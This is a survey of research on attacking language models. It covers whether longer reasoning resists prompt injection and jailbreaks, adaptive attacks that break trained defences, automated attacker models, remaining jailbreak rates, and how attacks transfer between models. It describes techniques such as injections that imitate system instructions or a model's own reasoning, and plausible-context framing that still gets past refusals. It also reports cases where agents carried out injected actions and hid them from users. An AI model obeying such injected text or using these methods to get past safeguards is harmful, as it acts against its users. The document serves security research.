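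The models received no such rule in the third test, which consisted of 450 plainly worded harmful requests. Here, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of the requests at every reasoning length. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for more reasoning to help.

Another possible explanation is that models decide whether to refuse before they start to reason. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict the final decision of four open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B, from the model's internal state at the first token of its chain of thought. Given two harmful requests, one that the model went on to refuse and one that it went on to answer, the classifier correctly identified which was which between 84% and 95% of the time. The first word alone was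 a poor predictor of the decision.

The rest of the chain of thought rarely changed the outcome. When Ri and colleagues kept the first fifth of a chain of thought and let the model write the rest several times, nearly all versions led to the same decision. The text switched between arguments for answering and for refusing in 15–34% of cases, but most of these switches had no measurable effect on the decision. If the decision is largely made at the first token, extending the reasoning from 100 tokens to 16,000 would change little.

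An early decision can still be right, since many requests are obviously harmful or obviously harmless. But thinking did not make the four models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Compared with no thinking, it made three of them more willing to answer both kinds, and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, more likely to refuse both. The effect can also be much larger and depend on the model. *Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that more reasoning effort helped GPT models resist one kind of jailbreak, but switching on thinking raised the same jailbreak's success rate on Qwen 3.6 35B from 43.5% to 95.2%.

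These models are all fairly small compared with frontier models. They may also have had less training in reasoning about safety than OpenAI's models, which were taught safety rules and trained to apply them through deliberative alignment.

### When attackers can read the reasoning

OpenAI and several other companies hide the full chain of thought from users, but open-weight models and some commercial services show it. Wu and colleagues therefore scored the chains of thought as well as the answers. Under this scoring, a model failed if the unwanted content appeared anywhere in its reasoning, even if the answer left it out.

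On this measure, longer reasoning made the models less robust. R1-Qwen-14B, from the DeepSeek-R1 family, resisted about 90% of injections with 100 tokens of reasoning and less than 20% with 16,000. Its resistance to revealing passwords fell by around 60 percentage points. For harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20 to 40 points.

The formula for repeated attack attempts suggests why, with tokens in place of attempts. Suppose that each token of the chain of thought has a probability of at least p of containing something the attacker wants, whatever came before it. The probability that this happens at least once in L tokens is then at least

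1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, this gives 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

The calculation assumes that the risk never drops below p. In practice, a model might recognise an injection early, ignore it and then write thousands of tokens about the user's task with hardly any further risk. Without the assumption, it follows only that the total risk cannot fall as the visible text grows, because a longer chain contains everything in the shorter one.

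How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants a password or dangerous instructions, the attack succeeds once they appear in reasoning that the attacker can read. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the answer or trigger an action. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a model that discusses an injected instruction in its reasoning and then ignores it has done little harm. The fall from 90% to below 20% is therefore one of their less worrying results, although it is the most dramatic.

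A mistake in the chain of thought is more serious if the model can act while it reasons. Many newer models search the web or run programs in the middle of their reasoning, so a mistake can have consequences before the model has finished thinking, and hiding the chain of thought would not prevent them. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write requests to outside tools in their reasoning. The resistance of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning fell from 100% with 100 tokens of reasoning to about 87% with 8,000.

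Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a competition run by Gray Swan, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### Attacks that damage what the model sees

OpenAI also tested a version of o1 that could read images, using photos with small pixel changes that outside researchers had designed to fool other models. Longer reasoning reduced the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%, where it levelled off, even though nobody had adapted the attack to o1.

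McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, offer the explanation that a model can only reason about an attacked image if it has first understood the image well enough. Their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) predicts that extra computation during answering will help more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Adversarial training brings attacked images closer to that data, so it should make later reasoning more useful.

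In one example, three image models described an adversarially altered photo of an American coot, a black water bird, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a label based on each description alone. The model without adversarial training described a person swimming. Claude chose "seashore", and extended thinking did not change its answer. The most adversarially trained model described a black bird that might be a duck. Given that description, Claude chose the wrong bird when it reasoned briefly and the right one when it reasoned for longer.

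The three image models were versions of LLaVA-v1.5, a small open-weight model that answers questions about pictures. The original had no adversarial training. In FARE, the part that processes images was briefly trained against changes of up to 2 out of 255 per pixel value. Delta2 had much more adversarial training, with changes of up to 8 out of 255.

In one experiment, an attacker with full access altered a picture to make the model name the wrong shape, texture or colour for an object. The prompt included a sentence that described the object correctly, and the defence was a rule telling the model to trust that sentence over the image if the two conflicted. McDonald and colleagues added computation by repeating the description. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed, out of a maximum of 100.

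| Model | Largest pixel change | No rule | Rule, sentence given once | Rule, sentence given five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 16 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE | 16 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Delta2 | 16 | Attack failed | Attack failed | Attack failed |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 64 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 64 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 64 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The defence helped Delta2 most, and it added more steps for FARE when the changes were closer in size to those in its training. Both findings fit the hypothesis, but most of Delta2's gain came from having the rule at all. Repeating the sentence raised its result from 50.8 steps to 63.2, a gain not much larger than the uncertainty in either figure. Repeating a correct answer is also a poor stand-in for reasoning, because the model does not have to work anything out.

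McDonald and colleagues ran a more relevant test, with an actual chain of thought. They used the same 200 attacked photos as OpenAI and asked each model to pick a label either immediately or after describing the photo in detail. The three small models chose from 30 labels and the two large ones from 1,000, so accuracy is not comparable between the two groups.

| Model | Clean photos, without and with a chain of thought | Attacked photos, without and with a chain of thought |
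|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5%, 82.0% | 38.0%, 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5%, 71.0% | 56.0%, 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0%, 72.5% | 62.0%, 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5%, 68.5% | 27.0%, 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0%, 67.5% | 13.0%, 18.0% |

The two adversarially trained models gained as much from a chain of thought on attacked photos as on clean ones. The other three gained at most about half as much on attacked photos. The large models had many times more parameters than the LLaVA models, so size did not make up for the missing training. But the differences are small in absolute terms. On attacked photos, the chain of thought corrected a net 13 answers for LLaVA-v1.5 and 19 for FARE, and a difference of six photos is weak evidence for a hypothesis.

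The last experiment used InternVL 3.5, a model with 20 billion parameters that can reason about an image for thousands of tokens. Longer reasoning added little robustness to the original model, but it helped significantly after McDonald and colleagues had adversarially trained the part that processes images. One photo showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

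However, more adversarial training did not always make reasoning more valuable. Some versions of InternVL were trained with more weight on robustness, which reduced their accuracy on clean photos, and they gained less from longer reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the available benefit. The two kinds of robustness may therefore support each other up to a point, and beyond that provide some of the same benefit.

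If the hypothesis is right, robustness from reasoning shares some of the limits of trained-in robustness, at least for images. The training that let these models reason about attacked photos used small pixel changes, and adversarially trained classifiers have often failed against other kinds of changes. A model that misperceives a new kind of attacked image will gain little from thinking about it for longer.

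### The conditions for reasoning to work

OpenAI's study lists four things that a model needs to respond safely under attack:

- It can divide its input into parts, telling data from instructions and more authoritative instructions from less authoritative ones.
- There are safety rules that say what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
- The model knows the rules, either from the prompt or from training.
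- It can apply the rules to the case at hand, even when the case is unlike anything in its training.

The researchers claim only that longer reasoning helps a model apply the rules. They compare the model to a judge, who may apply the law more reliably with more time but depends on others to have written it well.

Applying a known rule to a strange case is the closest of the four to general reasoning. Models also gain this ability through training, but by learning to solve many kinds of problems rather than by practising against attacks. People supply the rules. A model can learn them through safety training, as the o1 models did, or the developer can put them in the prompt, as Wu and colleagues did.

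Explicit instructions in the prompt to resist injections can be surprisingly effective. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injections on agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, such as fixing programs and organising files. On a selection of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, such instructions cut the average attack success rate across five models from 58.2% to 14.3%. This required no further training, but one of the models completed noticeably fewer of its tasks. The attacks were not adapted to the new instructions, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

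The ability to tell the parts of the input apart is harder to supply. In the main *INFUSE* test, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but only 8.4% of the time against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often mistook an injected instruction for a necessary step in the user's task and carried out both. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so it was competent at the work. But it misjudged who had given the instruction, and reasoning well from that mistake only helped the attacker.

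Labelling each piece of text with its source lowered the average attack success rate by 32.5 points on the vulnerable tasks, which suggests that part of the problem is how developers present the input. Labels may not be enough when an attacker imitates a source the model trusts. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports that injected text resembling a model's own reasoning succeeded up to 50% of the time in tests where ordinary injections with the same goals always failed. Models probably have to learn from training which parts of their input to trust, and a longer chain of thought offers no protection if the model treats the attacker's text as its own reasoning.

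*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested longer reasoning against a much stronger attacker than the ones OpenAI had used for web pages. The attacker was a small language model trained to write prompt injections, first against weaker OpenAI models and then against GPT-5.6 Terra. Before this training, it never succeeded against Terra. Afterwards, it succeeded in 19.4% of single attempts when Terra used low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium effort and 17.6% at high effort. With ten attempts at each of 560 test cases, the rates were 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%.

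As in OpenAI's study, more reasoning lowered the attack success rate, but here the rate stayed far from zero. OpenAI's human red-teamers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level of reasoning as at the lowest. Against the trained attacker, raising reasoning effort from low to high reduced the number of successful attacks by only about a tenth.

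## Trained defences against attackers who adapt, from October 2025

Longer reasoning made little difference when Yin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra against a trained attacker. Trained defences had already faced attackers of this kind in October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

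### One loop, four kinds of attacker

All the attacks followed the same loop, in which the attacker proposes candidate prompts or injections, scores how close each came to working, then keeps and revises the promising ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop using gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human attackers.

Gradient attacks such as GCG are slow and unreliable on language models, and the researchers used one against only a single defence.

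With reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model in training. It writes a candidate attack, reads the defended system's output and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. After 32 sessions on the same case, training makes the model more likely to use the approaches from the better sessions. Against one defence, the attacker failed almost completely at first, then found a few attacks that partly worked and quickly refined them.

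The search attack keeps a pool of candidates and involves no training. General reasoning helped the attacker here, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, set to think for as long as it could, read a selection of earlier attempts with their results and wrote new ones. Another model graded the new attempts from 1 to 10, which gave the search something to improve on before its first success. The search could make up to 800 queries per case but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

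For the human attacks, the researchers ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and checked the successes by hand. An automatic score alone would have misled them, because one attacker learned to raise it by repeating a phrase many times. The repetition made the target more likely to echo the phrase but revealed nothing about the defence.

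### Three defences built by training

StruQ and Meta SecAlign defend against prompt injection. In StruQ, the developer puts the user's instruction and the untrusted data into separately marked fields. The model is then fine-tuned to ignore instructions injected into the data, using examples of such attacks.

*SecAlign* (2024) replaced the single correct answer with a preference between two answers, and *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) refined the recipe. The developer takes one task from a dataset, such as summarising a review, and inserts another, such as translating a sentence, at a random position in the review. The original model answers each task separately. Its answer to the user's task, y₊, is the preferred one, and its answer to the inserted task, y₋, is the rejected one. Training minimises

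−ln σ( β [ ln(π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − ln(π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)) ] )

where x is the input with the injection, π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer 100 times more likely and the rejected one 100 times less likely, the loss falls to 0.34. Both answers come from the model itself, so training changes little apart from how it handles injections.

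Circuit Breakers is a defence against jailbreaks that works on the model's activations. As Shah and colleagues describe it, fine-tuning redirects the activations for harmful material to a part of the model's internal space that is unrelated to the original one. If h₀ is the original model's activation vector and h the new one, training minimises roughly

max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text, plus ‖h − h₀‖ on harmless text.

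The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When a trained model starts to produce harmful content, its internal state should no longer resemble the state that produced such content before training. This looked promising against new jailbreaks because the defence targets the harmful content, however the attacker elicits it.

All three defences failed. The reinforcement-learning attacker broke StruQ in every case tested, mostly by writing data that imitated system-level instructions. It also broke Circuit Breakers on 100% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

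The result for Meta SecAlign is more informative because it can be compared with its base model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools to handle email, messages and travel bookings. The table also includes two other models to which they added no defence.

| Model | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
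|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Meta SecAlign's developers had reported 2% under static attacks, close to the 5% measured here. The model's training examples involved no tools, but its resistance to static attacks generalised to an agent that used them. This robustness only delayed the adaptive search, raising the median number of queries from 14 to 37.

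Longer reasoning had given o1-preview a similar gain, roughly doubling the number of attempts OpenAI's red-teamers needed. The comparison is loose because the attackers and goals were different. But neither increase would do much to slow an attacker who can automate the attempts.

### Prompts, filters and people

Defences that didn't require training the model did no better. Two of them try to keep the model on the user's task, either by marking the trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a required step in the user's task, so reminding the model of the user's task didn't stop it. GPT-5 also mistook the attacker's task for part of the user's task in the *INFUSE* tests.

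The results also depended on the model. Marking the trusted text cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, but left it at 99% against each of the other three models in the table.

Filters are separate classifiers meant to detect injections before the model acts on them. The search had access to each filter's confidence score. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, it succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%.

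MELON relies on attackers not knowing how it works. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and treats any action that appears in both runs as caused by an injection. The search succeeded 76% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B when it had no information about this design. An attacker who knew the design could write injections that behaved differently in the second run, and succeeded 95% of the time.

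People were the most successful attackers. In 29 cases that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. However, this compares a group of people with a single run of the search. Three people attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### Why a fixed list of attacks teaches too little

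Nasr and colleagues trace the failure of the trained defences to the attacks used in training. Meta SecAlign, for example, draws each attack A from a fixed set of ways to insert a task. Its training therefore lowers an average:

min_θ E_(A ∈ list) [L(θ, A)]

The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues instead lowers the loss on the worst attack the program can find against the current model.

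A model can do very well on average by learning a feature the listed attacks share, such as a typical phrasing, but the training doesn't reward it for resisting attacks that lack this feature. Training against the worst case removes such shortcuts, because the program will look for an attack that avoids them. Training against the worst case also distinguished the image defences that lasted from those that did not, though even the lasting ones were reliable only against the kinds of change used in training.

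Finding the worst case is much harder in language than in images, where the allowed changes are small and seven calculations are enough to find a damaging one. An injection can be any text. GCG in its original form makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to optimise a single string of 20 tokens. Repeating that for every training example would take a very large amount of computation, which helps explain why developers relied on fixed lists.

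SecAlign's developers knew of the problem. They did not regard their method as a complete solution, and suggested customising optimised injections to the model at every fine-tuning step. Other researchers have since proposed training attacker and defender together. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) criticises conventional safety training as a "reactive, disjoint loop" and has the two sides learn against each other. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also argues that joint training can make the defender more robust.

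The defence that does better on a static test can do worse against an attacker who adapts. Shah and colleagues compared ACT and BCT on GPT-OSS-20B. On one static benchmark of prompt injections, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against BCT and 29.6% against ACT. But an attacker trained on each defended model succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

One can object that Nasr and colleagues set an unfair standard, because they put no limit on the attacker's computing power and do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can overcome it in a day. Their standard is right for judging a claim that a defence stops attacks, but it is less useful for deciding whether to deploy the defence. A criminal who has to send 37 emails instead of 14 gives the victim more chances to notice. Nasr and colleagues accept this point for filters, which they consider useful against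 unsophisticated attackers.

### Developers who keep attacking their own models

Large developers have the resources to generate new attacks continually. Shi and colleagues described Google DeepMind's approach in May 2025. The company runs a set of adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini and trains the model on what it finds. Several of these researchers later took part in the attack on the 12 defences.

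The training made Gemini more resistant to known attacks, but the tests used the same attack algorithms as the training, so the improvement is little evidence of resistance to other methods. Google also found that greater capability did not automatically make Gemini more robust. In the AgentDojo tests a few months later, the search broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every case, typically within 13 queries.

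By April 2026, Google had extended the process. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says the company collects attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers and public reports. A program then generates many variants of each attack, and Google uses some to train its defences and others to test them. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no rate. Testing on held-back variants is a sensible way to check that the model has not just memorised its training examples. But all the variants are based on attacks Google already knows, so good results on them do not establish robustness to new kinds of attack.

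OpenAI trains the attacker as well. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker for Atlas, a browser whose agent can click and type for the user. While reasoning, the attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the agent would have produced in response. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again before finalizing it. This gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, because OpenAI hides the agent's full reasoning from users.

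In one test, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the newly discovered class of attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company published no attack success rates from before or after the training, and wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It says it aims to make attacks more difficult and expensive.

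The figures came in July 2026 with GPT-Red, the attacker model OpenAI used in training GPT-5.6. GPT-Red learned by playing against a varied group of defender models, earning rewards for successful attacks. The defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and still finishing their tasks, because otherwise they could win by doing nothing. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest training runs after pretraining.

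GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios that differed from those in its training, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. In the AgentDojo tests the previous autumn, people had beaten the automated search. The two comparisons used different targets and people, but a specialised attacker can evidently now find many injections that people miss. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also took control of a real vending machine in OpenAI's office and made it sell an item worth over $100 for 50 cents.

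OpenAI reports that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder, a news site, points out that about 3.8% of a set of stronger injections still succeed against the model, and that a sizeable number would get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks after GPT-Red had finished its own training. GPT-Red could still revise its attempts, but it had not been trained against GPT-5.6 Sol.

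An attacker can do much better after training against the current version of its target. The ring attack failed against a retrained KataGo until the attacker had trained against the new version too. Yin and colleagues' attacker, which did train against GPT-5.6 Terra, succeeded in nearly 20% of single attempts, compared with the 0.05% success rate against Sol. Terra is less capable than Sol, and the two attackers faced different test cases, so the gap has several possible causes. Such a gap would still be expected if adversarial training had made the GPT-5.6 models very robust to one attacker and much less robust to the next.

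### What still works against Claude

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) red-teamed three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests to see which jailbreaks remain. Open-weight models without refusals wrote the adaptive and persuasive attacks. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

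| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and stock role play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated revision after each refusal | 7.66% (partial) | 4.70% (partial) | Not tested |
| Search that branches out from promising attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The search figure for Opus 4.8 is lower than the 11.5% in the study's first version, which used three judges, including one that accepted nearly everything.

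Fixed disguises, such as codes, often worked on GPT-4 in 2023 but now almost never work. In Franco's tests, nearly 47,000 such attempts succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5.

The attacks that still succeed leave the request undisguised and give it a plausible context, such as security training or a novel. They also tend to succeed early. About half of the search's successes against Fable 5 came at its first step. Much of the benefit of an adaptive attack seems to come from finding a context that suits the particular request, and relatively little from persistence.

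Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 partly because it declined to reply more often. It returned an empty reply to 44% of the attempts in the search and persuasion tests, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Declining is a good defence against a harmful request, but it does not improve the model's judgement when it does reply. Among the attempts that got an answer, the search succeeded at almost the same rate against both models, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Persuasion still succeeded less often against Fable 5, at 0.7% compared with 3.1%.

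The newer Fable 5.1 lost that advantage. A single persuasive rewording succeeded 7.63% of the time against it, about 18 times as often as against Fable 5. However, the search's success rate on requests that endanger children fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase, but a stronger attacker would not explain the improvement on child safety. Anthropic's training probably changed which requests the model would comply with, making it more robust in some areas and less robust in others. A model can therefore lack robustness that its predecessor learned.

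These rates are for models that Franco accessed through a programming interface, without the monitoring and other safeguards of a full product. The adaptive attacks used fairly small models, with about 30 billion parameters, that had not been trained against Claude, so a specialised attacker would probably do better.

### Reasoning models against the same attackers

By late 2025, researchers had tested trained defences much harder than they had tested reasoning. StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers had faced attackers that trained against them or made hundreds of queries per case. OpenAI's first tests of longer reasoning against injected instructions had used an attacker with at most 25 tries, and Wu and colleagues had used static injections. Some of these reasoning tests found near-zero attack success rates, but so had static tests of Meta SecAlign, against which adaptive attacks succeeded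 96% of the time. The two lines of research also used different models, since StruQ and SecAlign were defences for models without a chain of thought. SecAlign's developers left reasoning models to future work.

Newer experiments have narrowed this gap, and reasoning alone has not done well in them. The AgentDojo search needed about as many queries to break Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, as to break Llama 3.3 70B, a non-reasoning model. GPT-5 Mini was the hardest target, harder even than Meta SecAlign. Its reasoning may not explain this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason too and GPT-5 Mini had also been through OpenAI's own safety training. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

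Their human competition provides a more direct comparison, because participants attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on and off. In two of the five cases without an added defence, thinking reduced the share of successful submissions, from 28.8% to 10.7% and from 9.3% to 4.7%. In the other three it rose, from 2.9% to 12.8%, from 2.7% to 5.0% and from 4.4% to 5.3%. These figures are rough, because participants varied in skill and effort, but they show no consistent benefit from thinking. The choice of model mattered more than the amount of thinking. In the cases where participants attacked GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini without an added defence, the share of successful submissions never exceeded 2.3%, whether reasoning effort was low or medium.

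*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine frontier reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation, with somewhat more positive results. Most held up significantly better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Half of the failures came from self-doubt or from giving in to social pressure. A method that uses a model's confidence to keep its answers stable had helped ordinary models, but it failed here because long reasoning had made the models overconfident.

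Attackers trained against a reasoning model succeed far more often. Shah and colleagues trained an attacker with only 1.5 billion parameters to write prompt injections against each of five small reasoning models. Given eight attempts per case, it succeeded against the undefended models in nearly every case. Injections that the researchers wrote by hand in ordinary language already worked 82–88% of the time, so the attacker didn't need exotic methods.

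*Heads of Security* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It used reinforcement learning to train attackers against GPT-OSS-20B, both in its original form and with SecAlign training added. On 100 goals not used in training, the attackers succeeded 97–100% of the time against the original model and 66–85% against the SecAlign version, depending on the reasoning effort. The trained defence was therefore weak, but it gave some protection that the model's reasoning had not. Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium did not help the SecAlign version. Attackers trained against it at low effort succeeded 82% of the time, and those trained against it at medium effort succeeded 85% of the time. The same attackers succeeded only 2–6% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, which they had not trained against.

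## Attacks that carry over from one model to another, 2025 to 2026

The attackers in *Heads of Security* may have done badly against GPT-5.6 Luna because they had learned in training to exploit weaknesses specific to GPT-OSS-20B, or because Luna is harder to break. Other attacks work on many models, including some their inventors never tested them on, so those models must share a weakness.

Attacks that carry over from one model to another matter for durability because a shared weakness is likely to outlast any one model. Testing a model on attacks made for other models also shows how general its defences are, because a model that stops only the attacks in its training has learned something narrow.

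### Why attacks transfer

For image classifiers, the training data partly explains why attacks transfer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features, patterns that predict the right label well but are brittle and mean nothing to people. On this account, the vulnerability is a side effect of learning the task from the data. Suppose photos of cats tend to have a certain faint texture. Two classifiers trained on those photos will probably both use the texture, and an attacker who alters it will fool both. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), such features can account for much of a classifier's accuracy, and attacks that target them transfer between models.

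Some attacks instead exploit a quirk of one classifier and do not transfer to others. Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples of this kind in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*.

Whether an attack transfers also depends on where the attacker intervenes. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, compare changes to a model's input with changes to its internal representation. In their simplest case, a network turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and calculates its output as w · φ(x). A second network holds the same numbers in rotated form, Q⁻¹φ(x), and has weights Qᵀw that undo the rotation:

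(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any attack on the input has the same effect on both. If the attacker instead adds a vector δ directly to the internal numbers, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation, the attack that does the most damage to the first network is as likely to help the second as to harm it. The average size of its effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on the first, or roughly 1% with H = 4,096 internal numbers.

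Gupta and colleagues then trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks on the pixels worked about as well on the other classifiers as on their original targets, while attacks on the internal layers mostly failed to transfer. The researchers also attacked language models using artificial token representations, much like OpenAI's strongest attack on its reasoning models. These attacks rarely transferred unless the two models' internal representations were closely aligned. Attacks written as text transferred better. A meaningless string optimised against two models succeeded up to 100% of the time on some of 14 others, but worked only in part or failed completely on the rest.

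Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how similar models are in this internal sense. They gave 20 open-weight models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and noted, for each prompt, which 100 others a model represented most similarly. The similarity of two models is the overlap between their sets of neighbouring pairs, G₁ and G₂:

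similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the score is 50/150, or 33%. The researchers also tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. A jailbreak's strength on one model was a good predictor of whether it would work on a similar model, but only sometimes of whether it would work on a dissimilar one.

They then trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. This made the two more similar, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more likely to work on the original. An attacker could therefore build an imitator of a commercial model to develop jailbreaks on, without sending the commercial model any harmful requests. But greater similarity may not be the only cause. The training data also included 5,120 refusals, and if these made the imitator harder to jailbreak, the attacks that still worked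 on it would have been stronger.

All this work traces shared weaknesses to what models learn in general training. Models that learn from similar text represent it in similar ways, so general training can give them the same vulnerabilities as well as the same abilities.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan has run two competitions large enough to study transfer between frontier models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the first, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts in March and April 2025 to get agents to break their rules. The competition covered 22 models and 44 scenarios, such as a shopping assistant that must not buy a gun for a user it knows is 14. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks hidden in data that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks in the user's messages.

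The competition's organisers tried successful attacks on other models and found that attacks that had beaten robust models usually beat weaker ones too. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. The organisers suggest using transfer as a rough measure of an attack's strength. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, Zou says that 15–50% of attacks also work on other models.

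Dziemian and colleagues published the results of the second competition in March 2026. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The models acted as agents that used tools such as email, worked on code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and then send the user a reply that did not reveal it. In one scenario, a marketing email told the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary.

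Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model, with an attack success rate of 8.5%, and participants broke it in all 37 main scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust, with a rate of 0.5%, and participants broke it in 13 of them. Anthropic had proposed the competition, but participants saw the models under random names. Open-weight models generally did worse than the Claude and GPT models. Meta SecAlign 70B, an open-weight model, was not among the most robust models even though it had been trained against a fixed set of injections.

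Thinking was off for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how the models behave without long reasoning. A long chain of thought cannot explain Opus 4.5's lead, but general competence that needs no written reasoning still could.

### Reading the transfer matrix

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once against every model that could handle its scenario. The table shows part of the resulting matrix.

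| Model the attacks had beaten | Number of attacks | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
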